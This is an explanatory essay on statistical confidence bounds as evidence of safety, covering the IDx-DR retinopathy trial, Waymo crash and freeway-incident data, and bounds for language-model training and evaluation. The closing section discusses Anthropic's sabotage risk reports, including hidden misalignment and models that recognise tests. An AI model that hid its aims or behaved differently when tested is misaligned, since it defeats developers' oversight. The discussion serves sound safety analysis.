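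There is some evidence of this in real systems. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a large recommender that promoted recently published content in some countries and not in others. Users in countries without the promotion also watched or read more new content if their tastes overlapped with those of users in countries that had it. This is a correlation, and the researchers say it is not fully rigorous evidence, but it fits the explanation that data from countries with the promotion had changed recommendations elsewhere.

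Jeunen suggests that companies share data between versions because it is simpler and gives every version more to learn from, and because companies often care more about improving a measure than about estimating the improvement accurately. Separating the data would stop the leak but can introduce another bias. A version tested on 5% of users would learn from a twentieth of the data it would have after release, so the test could make a good version look worse than it is.

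## Bounds required of medical diagnostic devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects companies that sell diagnostic software in the United States to provide high-confidence bounds as evidence of accuracy, whereas Netflix and Adobe used such bounds by choice. One diagnostic product, IDx-DR, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. In 2018, it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

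### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training, and the software reported whether it detected more than mild disease. Expert photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist centre graded these images without knowing the software's answers, and the majority grade counted as the truth.

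The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears. With input from FDA, the researchers set floors in advance of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The trial would succeed only if the 97.5% lower bound on each measure was above its floor.

To plan the sample size, the researchers assumed that the true figures were 85% and 82.5%. They calculated that 149 people with the disease and 682 without it would give at least an 85% chance of success on each measure. Partway through, they began looking for people with high blood sugar, who were more likely to have retinopathy. In the end, 819 participants had usable results.

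| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 75% | 77.5% |
| Planning assumption | 85% | 82.5% |
| Correct results | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Observed rate | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| 97.5% lower bound (Clopper–Pearson) | 81.9% | 86.9% |
| Fewest correct results needed to pass | 161 | 502 |

The last two rows apply the exact method to the raw counts. The trial used a regression, which also corrected specificity for the extra high-risk participants. The regression gave lower limits of 81.8% and 88.3%, so both methods lead to the same decision.

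The article's abstract makes the result seem stronger, because it lists 85% and 82.5% as the endpoints that the system exceeded. FDA's summary of its decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, calls them "performance thresholds". The estimated sensitivity did exceed 85%, but its lower bound did not. If the lower bound had been required to exceed 85%, the trial would have failed. Meeting that requirement at the observed sensitivity would have taken about 880 people with retinopathy, more than four times as many as the trial had.

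### Why the lower bound decides

Suppose the software really caught only 75% of cases. If the trial had only required the observed rate to reach the floor, the software would have passed about half the time by luck. Under the actual rule, it had to catch at least 161 of 198 cases, and its chance of doing so was about 2%.

The lower bound also depends on the size of the trial. A result of 35 out of 40 is 87.5%, almost the same rate as in the IDx-DR trial, but its lower bound is 73%, so the device would have failed. If passing depended on the average, a company with a mediocre device would do best to run a small trial, where luck matters more. Using the lower bound instead makes a small trial harder to pass.

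Devices that are only slightly better than the floor would often fail this requirement. With 198 diseased participants, software with a true sensitivity of 80% would have passed only about 35% of the time. The company can improve those odds by recruiting more participants, so the party that benefits from a release pays to reduce the uncertainty.

Even the crudest exact bound, Hoeffding's, would have been above the floor in this trial. Its margin for 198 people at this confidence level is 9.7 percentage points, which gives a lower bound of 77.7%. Unlike the patients in the sepsis records, each participant provided one equally weighted yes-or-no result.

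The researchers also took steps to keep the bound's assumptions valid. They fixed the software before the trial, had an outside firm block the company's access to the results, and did not analyse the data early. Missing results remained a weakness, because the reading centre could not supply a complete grade for 40 participants. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore recalculated as if the software had been wrong about all 40. The lower limit on sensitivity fell to 76.7%, still above the floor.

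The software rejected the photographs of another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses gives a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, with a lower bound of 77.4%. This is a severe count because, under the instructions, clinics should retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

### What FDA asks for

IDx-DR was the first device of its kind, so the FDA created a new category for it. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that later devices of the same type can use the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The rules for the category require a confidence interval for every performance measure, in the evidence and on the label. Companies must also justify treating several images of one patient as independent.

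The most detailed advice for AI devices in general is in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (draft, January 2025). It recommends setting the criteria for success in advance, for example that a confidence limit must meet a performance goal. It calls relying on point estimates in the main analysis "not generally acceptable". The usual interval is two-sided with 95% confidence, so its lower end is a 97.5% lower bound like those in the IDx-DR trial.

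Companies should also justify the goal itself on clinical grounds, because no statistical formula can justify it. Earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale used for IDx-DR. The 75% floor for IDx-DR was higher than all three averages.

The advice on subgroups is weaker. FDA recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, among other factors, but a subgroup needs a large enough sample for a statistical test only if the company makes a specific claim about it. Other subgroups may be too small to give a useful bound. In the IDx-DR trial, only 12 of the 819 analysed participants were Asian. If three of them had retinopathy, as the overall rate suggests, and the software caught all three, the lower bound on sensitivity for Asian patients would be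 29%.

FDA's draft is not binding, and companies may propose other approaches. It was still a draft in October 2026, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The FDA has issued final guidance on how companies can update a device after release. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a company can submit a plan for future changes along with its device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the device must remain safe and effective, and the plan includes performance requirements for the changes.

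FDA has not yet decided what to require of generative AI medical devices. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper and invited comments on how to evaluate such devices before and after release (FDA, 2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It also notes concerns that these devices may give different answers to the same input and that their makers may keep adjusting them after release. Repeated runs can measure this variation in answers, but a bound computed before an adjustment does not cover the adjusted device.

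### Devices that skip a prospective trial

A prospective trial tests a finished device on patients recruited for the study, as the IDx-DR trial did. The FDA also accepts retrospective studies, in which a company runs its device on archived images or records. Depending on the device, laboratory tests can supply some or all of the evidence.

A bound computed from archived data can be as tight as one from a trial, but it may describe easier conditions. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, about ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap: newly trained staff took the clinic photographs, the trial's reference images showed more than twice as much of the retina, and the laboratory patients were probably less representative. A larger archive would have narrowed the interval around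 97% without accounting for these differences.

Updates can also reach patients without a new trial. The FDA cleared a modified IDx-DR in June 2021. According to Innolitics, the company's summary stated that the modifications did not affect clinical performance and referred to the original trial.

Some products reach users without prior authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that companies in a pilot programme called TEMPO collect real-world data while exempt from FDA's usual requirements. One participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Other software falls outside FDA's review. The glucose-sensor company Dexcom, for instance, added a generative AI feature that gives wellness recommendations and said the feature needed no submission.

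Some software that supports doctors' decisions doesn't legally count as a device either. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* lists the criteria for this exemption. One of them rules out software intended to analyse medical images, so a retinopathy detector can't avoid review this way. Makers of such detectors have continued to run prospective trials. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of a rival system, AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients in total.

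### Intervals in research papers

Medical imaging researchers seldom publish even a simple confidence interval. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined the 730 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference in the field. They selected all 221 on segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour in an image. Two people screened each paper independently, and others resolved their disagreements.

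Only one of the 221 papers gave a confidence interval for its model's performance. More than half (54.8%) reported no measure of variability, and 21% gave a standard deviation. Yet 83.3% claimed to outperform the best existing methods.

The missing confidence interval takes only a short calculation. Segmentation papers usually report the average Dice score, which measures how well the software's outline overlaps an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If a model averages 0.80 on 100 patients with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% margin of error is about 1.98 × 0.15 / √100, or 0.03, so the interval runs from 0.77 to 0.83.

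Christodoulou and colleagues did this calculation for the 77 papers that supplied enough information. They estimated missing standard deviations from the average scores, a method that worked well when they tested it on data from 56 past competitions. The typical interval was 0.03 wide, while the best method typically led the second best by 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the second-best method's average fell inside the best method's interval.

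Some of those leads may still be real. Both methods usually process the same images, so an analyst can compute an interval for the difference between their scores, which may be much narrower than the interval for either score. If one method beats the other by about 0.01 on nearly every image, the lead is real even though the separate intervals overlap. Readers can't check this when a paper reports only averages.

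Bean and colleagues found a similar gap in papers on tests for language models. Medical imaging researchers have begun to study the issue more closely. For example, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) is a large-scale investigation of confidence intervals.

### When the reader can refuse

Comparing papers with device trials helps test explanations for why bounds are rare. Medical imaging accounted for more than 530 of the first 692 AI healthcare products that the FDA approved, so the two groups work on similar technology. Both usually compare software with expert answers, and both could use introductory statistics. Loose bounds can't explain why 220 of 221 papers left out an interval. Neither can the cost of collecting test data, because the researchers had already collected it.

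Asking researchers to report uncertainty has not been enough. MICCAI's reproducibility checklist asks authors to report variation, such as error bars, yet the conference still published more than a hundred papers without it. FDA can keep a device off the market if the evidence is inadequate. Researchers seem to omit intervals because they face no penalty for doing so, and the one-line calculation becomes routine when someone who can reject their work insists on it.

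This evidence is limited because a company seeking permission to use its device on patients has a different need for a guarantee than a researcher introducing an idea in a paper. IDx-DR is also only one product, and counting the intervals in a large sample of FDA's public device summaries would give a fairer comparison. Most importantly, the calculation is easy only because suitable data exist. A regulator could demand a bound on a sepsis treatment policy, but there would still be too few patients to compute a useful one.

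### What the bound leaves open

The 81.9% bound applies to one version of the software, used with one camera model, the Topcon NW400, on patients like those in the trial. FDA authorised IDx-DR only for that model. In a separate study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each on two NW400 cameras. The software produced the same result every time for 23 of them. This is good evidence that results don't depend on who takes the photograph, but the study didn't test other camera models.

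The company ran a new trial when it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the trial, which enrolled participants at eight primary care clinics in 2023. The new camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina, so the old bound would have been little help in judging how well the system performs with it.

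Other clinics may also differ from the ten in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of site on accuracy, but the trial had 198 diseased participants, about 20 per clinic, so only a large difference would have been easy to detect. FDA suggests three geographically diverse sites may be enough for some devices.

Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the chance that a flagged patient has the disease depends on how common it is among the patients tested. In the trial, 24% of participants had more than mild retinopathy, and 73% of those the software flagged had it. At a clinic where 10% have it, only about 48% of flagged patients would. The disease was common in the trial partly because the researchers had sought out people at higher risk. Abràmoff and colleagues deliberately did not correct sensitivity for this, so the bound might be too high for a clinic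 whose patients have milder, harder-to-detect disease.

Patients and equipment can also change after a device's release, which is a reason to keep measuring performance. FDA encourages companies to do so but generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for 510(k) devices. It can require one for first-of-a-kind and high-risk devices. If a company tests each updated version on the same archived images, the risk of error grows with each test unless the company corrects for the reuse or collects new images.

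Finally, the trial measured the software's agreement with expert graders and did not track patients' vision. Patients flagged by the software still have to see an eye specialist and get treatment. If half of them never went, a sensitivity of 87% would mean that a specialist examined only about 44% of those with the disease.

The software could still do a lot of good by reaching people who would otherwise go unscreened, since fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. This is direct evidence of a benefit that the accuracy bound doesn't measure, although completing screening doesn't guarantee that patients keep their sight.

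## Bounds on crash rates from miles driven by driverless cars

The IDx-DR trial needed only a few hundred patients because about a quarter of them had the disease. Road deaths are much rarer. People in the United States drive about 92 million miles for every death, so a company testing a driverless car before release will probably never see a fatal crash.

### Three divided by n

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

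$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000. A better inequality wouldn't help, because a system with that failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures of chatbots and agents.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats each mile driven as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

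Any death during the test raises the requirement:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Many safe cars would fail the 275-million-mile test. A car with half the fatality rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing it without a death.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if its death rate were 20% lower, a company would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the normal curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy matters little for this figure, because about 99 deaths would occur over 11 billion miles.

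Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match that rate.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas that Waymo analyses. They had about 183 crashes in which anyone reported an injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo plots the 95% confidence interval for this reduction on a chart, and the counts imply that it runs from about 79% to 85%.

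The counts of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were about 3 and 58, a reduction of 95%, with an interval from about 85% to 99%.

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo's researchers kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city. They counted each vehicle in a crash separately, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles' miles. Counting it once would make humans look almost twice as safe as they are.

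The largest correction is for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, an estimated 32% of the total. Without it, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The confidence interval doesn't account for errors in this correction, and Waymo acknowledges that the unreported share may vary by city. But no plausible correction would eliminate a reduction this large.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. This measure includes crashes without injuries, so this percentage isn't directly comparable to the earlier one.

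### What the miles can't show about deaths

Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it isn't enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category and says it hasn't driven enough miles to analyse them separately.

If none of the three crashes in that category was fatal, the 95% upper bound would be roughly 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about the same as the national death rate. If all three were fatal, the bound would be roughly 2.9. The national rate is an imperfect comparison because it counts deaths rather than fatal crashes and includes freeway driving.

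Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so any bound on deaths depends partly on how other people drive. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas is not among the five areas in Waymo's analysis, but a similar death in one of them would count in full.

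Indirect evidence suggests that the cars would prevent deaths. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This result assumes that the simulation is accurate, while inferring fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries assumes that deaths would fall by a similar proportion. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but the crash counts don't establish either.

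### Evidence before release

Waymo could collect these miles only by putting cars on the road without drivers, so the bound could not have justified the first release. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the evidence available early on, which came from 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators in the car. That was enough to detect moderate to large differences in low-severity events. But even with no deaths, it would have bounded the death rate only at 49 per 100 million miles, 45 times the human rate. Operators could also take over before a crash, so analysts had to simulate what the car would have done.

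Before it releases new software, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured argument of the kind that railway engineers write. Its staff test each candidate version against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and the company's operations. One test compares the software with a model of a sober human driver who is watching the hazard, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo says that it uses this process to decide whether a version is "safe enough", and that it uses crash statistics afterwards to check the process. Its description doesn't give a probability that the process will approve an unsafe version.

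Regulators also review documents. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan that Waymo submitted for a larger service area and a new vehicle.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended simulation, tests of specific scenarios, pilot programmes, and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. A pilot can produce a bound on injury crashes fairly soon. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), researchers found an 80% reduction in injury crashes after only 7.1 million driverless miles.

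### Pooled software versions and cities

The main weakness of the 82% figure is that different versions of Waymo's system drove the 271.3 million miles. Waymo has repeatedly changed its software and vehicles, and most of its analyses combine data from different versions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes this objection in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

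Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data would leave too little for firm conclusions. The first point is correct. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a total of 170.7 million miles in four cities through the end of 2025. Waymo drove about 92 million more in the same cities over the next six months, or roughly 15 million a month.

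Suppose the whole fleet uses a new version for a month, drives 15 million miles, and has 10 injury crashes, which is about the usual rate. Human drivers would have had 57 over that distance, so an analyst could say with 95% confidence that the new version's injury crash rate is at least 70% lower than theirs. A month would then be enough to check the new version for injury crashes. But human drivers would have had only about three serious crashes over the same distance, so even a month without one would barely show that the new version was safer than human drivers.

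The pooled average changes slowly if a version is bad. If the new version had 57 injury crashes, which is no better than human drivers, adding its miles to the total would lower the overall reduction only from 82% to 78%.

Pooling cities also hides differences. This table applies the zero-failure rule, or its equivalent for one or more failures, to Waymo's serious-crash figures.

| Area | Million miles | Reduction in injury crashes | Serious crashes | Expected from human drivers | 95% upper bound, relative to human rate |
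|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 71% | 1 | 9.5 | 50% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 90% | 2 | 32.6 | 19% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 65% | 0 | 10.1 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 84% | 0 | 3.6 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 87% | 0 | 1.9 | 158% |
| All | 271.3 | 82% | 3 | 58 | 13% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but the true rate there could be more than one and a half times the human rate. The overall result depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the serious crashes expected from human drivers.

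The insurers' institute found a different pattern. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers, which the 68% average doesn't show. The institute's study used about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, so the period as well as the type of crash may explain the disagreement.

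### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. Its safety comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has too few freeway miles to analyze separately.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to drive around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Sataua reports that Waymo had also paused rides in May because of similar incidents, then made changes and gradually resumed them from late July.

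Waymo also issued two recalls covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. One of the recalls still had no fix at the end of November.

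These incidents would not have changed the 82% figure even if it had included freeways, because it counts only crashes with injuries. A serious weakness that does cause crashes can also have little effect on an average. If one mile in 10,000 involved an unusual situation in which the software was a hundred times as dangerous as a human driver, that would add about ten injury crashes over 271.3 million miles and lower the overall reduction from 82% to 81%.

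Eleven incidents without a collision are also too few to show that driving into closed lanes is fairly safe. If the incidents were independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision would be 24% per incident. The incidents probably weren't independent, since three of the cars entered the same closure on the same day, so the evidence is even weaker. Cars that share software can also share a fault, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't make thousands of others likely to repeat it.

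### Why the average still matters

For public health, the total number of injuries matters more than whether a car handles every situation well. Human drivers also do badly in unusual situations, and the average injury rate includes any injuries that result. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, including 55 fewer serious or fatal ones. In an earlier update, it estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin makes the public-health case in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, though he also wants independent checks on the companies' data.

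The journalist David Zipper is more sceptical. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), he argues that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if the technology does prove safer. His doubt about safety is fair for deaths, but there is now strong evidence that robotaxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the surface streets where Waymo operates.

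The public-health argument is therefore a good reason to keep the taxis running on those streets, which California's order allowed. It is a much weaker reason to allow freeway service, because Waymo has published no comparable average for freeways. Expansion also requires a way to notice if the average gets worse. The insurers' institute reported favourable results but warned that the present data collection system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a ...".

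## Safety guarantees for language models

Performance bounds should be easier to compute for language models than for self-driving cars, because developers can collect test data faster. A computer can run thousands of prompts through a language model in an hour, while Waymo's fleet takes about a month to drive 15 million miles. Researchers have computed some bounds for small language models, but Anthropic, a leading developer, relies mainly on qualitative arguments for the safety of its most capable models.

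### Training a chatbot under a safety constraint

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that this model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes a version called HC-RLHF, which follows the Seldonian template of a candidate search and a safety test.

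HC-RLHF uses two scores. A reward model learns which of two answers people find more helpful, and a cost model learns which they find more harmful. If two answers have costs $C_1$ and $C_2$, the cost model predicts that people will call the first one more harmful with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C_1-C_2)}}$$

An answer whose cost is 2 higher than another's would seem the more harmful of the two 88% of the time. The chatbot's average cost must not exceed a threshold, τ.

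During training, the algorithm maximises the reward while keeping the average cost plus a safety margin below τ. This margin is at least twice as wide as the one in the later safety test. From the costs of n answers to held-out prompts, with average $\bar{C}$ and standard deviation s, the test computes an upper bound by Student's t-test:

$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The model passes if this bound is at most τ. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the margin is only 0.02 standard deviations, so the bound is tight enough to use. The bound is approximate, and an exact one would require known limits on the costs.

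### What 30 clean trials show

The researchers ran 30 trials on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, at δ = 0.1 and τ = 0. Each trial trained on 1,000 prompts drawn with replacement from the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set.

Under the zero-failure rule, 30 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of $1 - 0.05^{1/30}$, or about 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. With 28 trials, the bound would have exceeded 10%. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 trials without a failure. The rule assumes that trials are independent, but these shared much of their data.

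A second experiment, on a model with 3 billion parameters, compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with the same kind of constraint but no margin or safety test. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five thresholds, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest, −9 and −12. The researchers ran only one trial per threshold and acknowledge that this can't establish a failure rate; one trial without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%.

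Safe RLHF also passed at τ = 0, the threshold used in the 30 trials. Those trials were therefore probably an easy test, and they provide little evidence of how often the safety test would stop a bad model.

### An average of a learned score

The guarantee covers the average cost, which can be low despite serious failures. A chatbot whose answers have a cost of −2 on 95% of prompts and +20 on the other 5% would average −0.9 and pass at τ = 0. In the experiments, the cost model rated between 1% and 3% of the HC-RLHF models' answers as harmful. A bound on the share of harmful answers would be more informative, and the Clopper–Pearson method would give one from the same 4,000 prompts.

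The threshold is also unreliable. The formula for people's choices uses only the differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine which cost marks the start of harm. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF drops those terms but still treats a cost above zero as harmful.

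A bound on a learned score can hold even when the score fails to capture what people care about, as with the inferred rewards of robots. To check for this, the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare answers to 100 new prompts. On harmlessness, it chose the larger HC-RLHF model's answer 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time. The gap in helpfulness, 55 to 30, is harder to attribute to chance.

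Finally, the guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the data. The researchers note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and leave that problem to future work.

### Limiting a model that already exists

HC-RLHF has to train the chatbot itself. Conformal Policy Control, the method with which Prinster and colleagues blend a trusted policy with a new one, leaves both models as they are and changes how often the new one's answers get through. If the trusted model gives answer a with probability $\pi_0(a)$ and the new model gives it with probability $\pi_1(a)$, the blend gives it with a probability proportional to

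$$\min\big(\pi_1(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\big)$$

Suppose a medical question has a cautious answer and a bold one. The trusted model gives the cautious answer 90% of the time, and the new model gives it 20% of the time.

| Cap (β) | Cautious answer | Bold answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 67% |
| 8 | 20% | 80% |

At β = 2, the system can draw answers from the new model, keep every cautious one and a quarter of the bold ones, and draw again after each rejection. This takes 2.5 draws per answer on average, so the added safety requires more computing time.

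To choose β, the algorithm starts close to the trusted model and raises the cap in small steps. At each step, it estimates the blend's harm from the trusted model's records, using importance weights, and adds an allowance for the next, unseen case. It stops before the total exceeds the user's tolerance, α. The theorem then limits the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \le \alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

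B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much replacing one of the records used would change the chosen cap. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.069.

This limit applies only to harm averaged over possible data sets, so it is weaker than a Seldonian guarantee. One experiment shows an advantage of the weaker guarantee. Prinster and colleagues removed doubtful claims from a chatbot's medical answers so that the share of false claims among the remaining claims stayed below a target. Their method kept at least as many true claims as a method with a high-probability guarantee, and often many more. This experiment used a related method that filters finished answers instead of blending two models.

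They tested the blending itself on choosing training data for prediction models and on designing sequences that imitate the structure of biological molecules. In the second task, more than 80% of the new model's proposals soon became infeasible without a cap. With a cap, the share of infeasible proposals followed the user's tolerance. A moderate cap, with a tolerance above 60%, led to slightly better designs because the search wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance that high may be fine for simulated molecules, but not for harm to people.

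The language model in that task had 14 million parameters and wrote sequences of 32 symbols. A chatbot's answers are much longer, and the ratio of the new model's probability to the trusted model's is multiplied across every token (a word or part of a word), much as importance weights were across website visits. If the new model gave each of 500 tokens a probability 5% higher than the trusted model did, the ratio for the whole answer would be about 39 billion. A cap low enough to keep the weights manageable would then keep the blend very close to the trusted model.

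The method also requires a stable mix of questions and the exact probabilities from both models, which a supplier may not reveal. The theorem assumes exact weights, but those take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. Prinster and colleagues attribute the usual practice of "train, deploy, and pray" to a lack of principled alternatives. But the first Seldonian methods are several years old and haven't displaced that practice.

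### Error bars on test scores

Most published evidence about language models consists of test scores, and a confidence interval for a test score is easy to calculate. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends reporting a standard error with every score and comparing results question by question when two models are given the same test. If questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the calculation should treat each group as a unit. On some popular tests, this made the standard error more than three times as large, in which case 900 questions provide less information than 100 independent ones.

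Miller's intervals rely on the normal curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the 2025 paper that warned about dependent questions, also warns that such intervals are too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 95% on a 30-question test, the 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 78% of the time, almost entirely because a perfect score produces an interval of zero width, an error that Clopper–Pearson avoids.

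Nobody seems to have counted how many system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, include confidence intervals. An interval describes the uncertainty in a score, but developers can use it to decide whether a model passes only if they set a minimum score in advance, as in the IDx-DR trial.

### How Anthropic argues that risk is low

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risk that its Claude models contribute to a catastrophe. One concern is misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A reader can't tell from the wording alone whether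 the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports the rating with a chain of claims: models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities, severe undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and other safeguards are "likely" to stop some of the remaining threats.

The "very unlikely" claim rests on four arguments, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. Weaker arguments can together support a stronger claim if they can fail separately. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability of hidden misalignment, and three further arguments each cut the odds by two-thirds. The probability falls to about 1% if the arguments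 are independent, but only to about 8% if all three fail whenever a model can recognise a test, because they then count as one argument.

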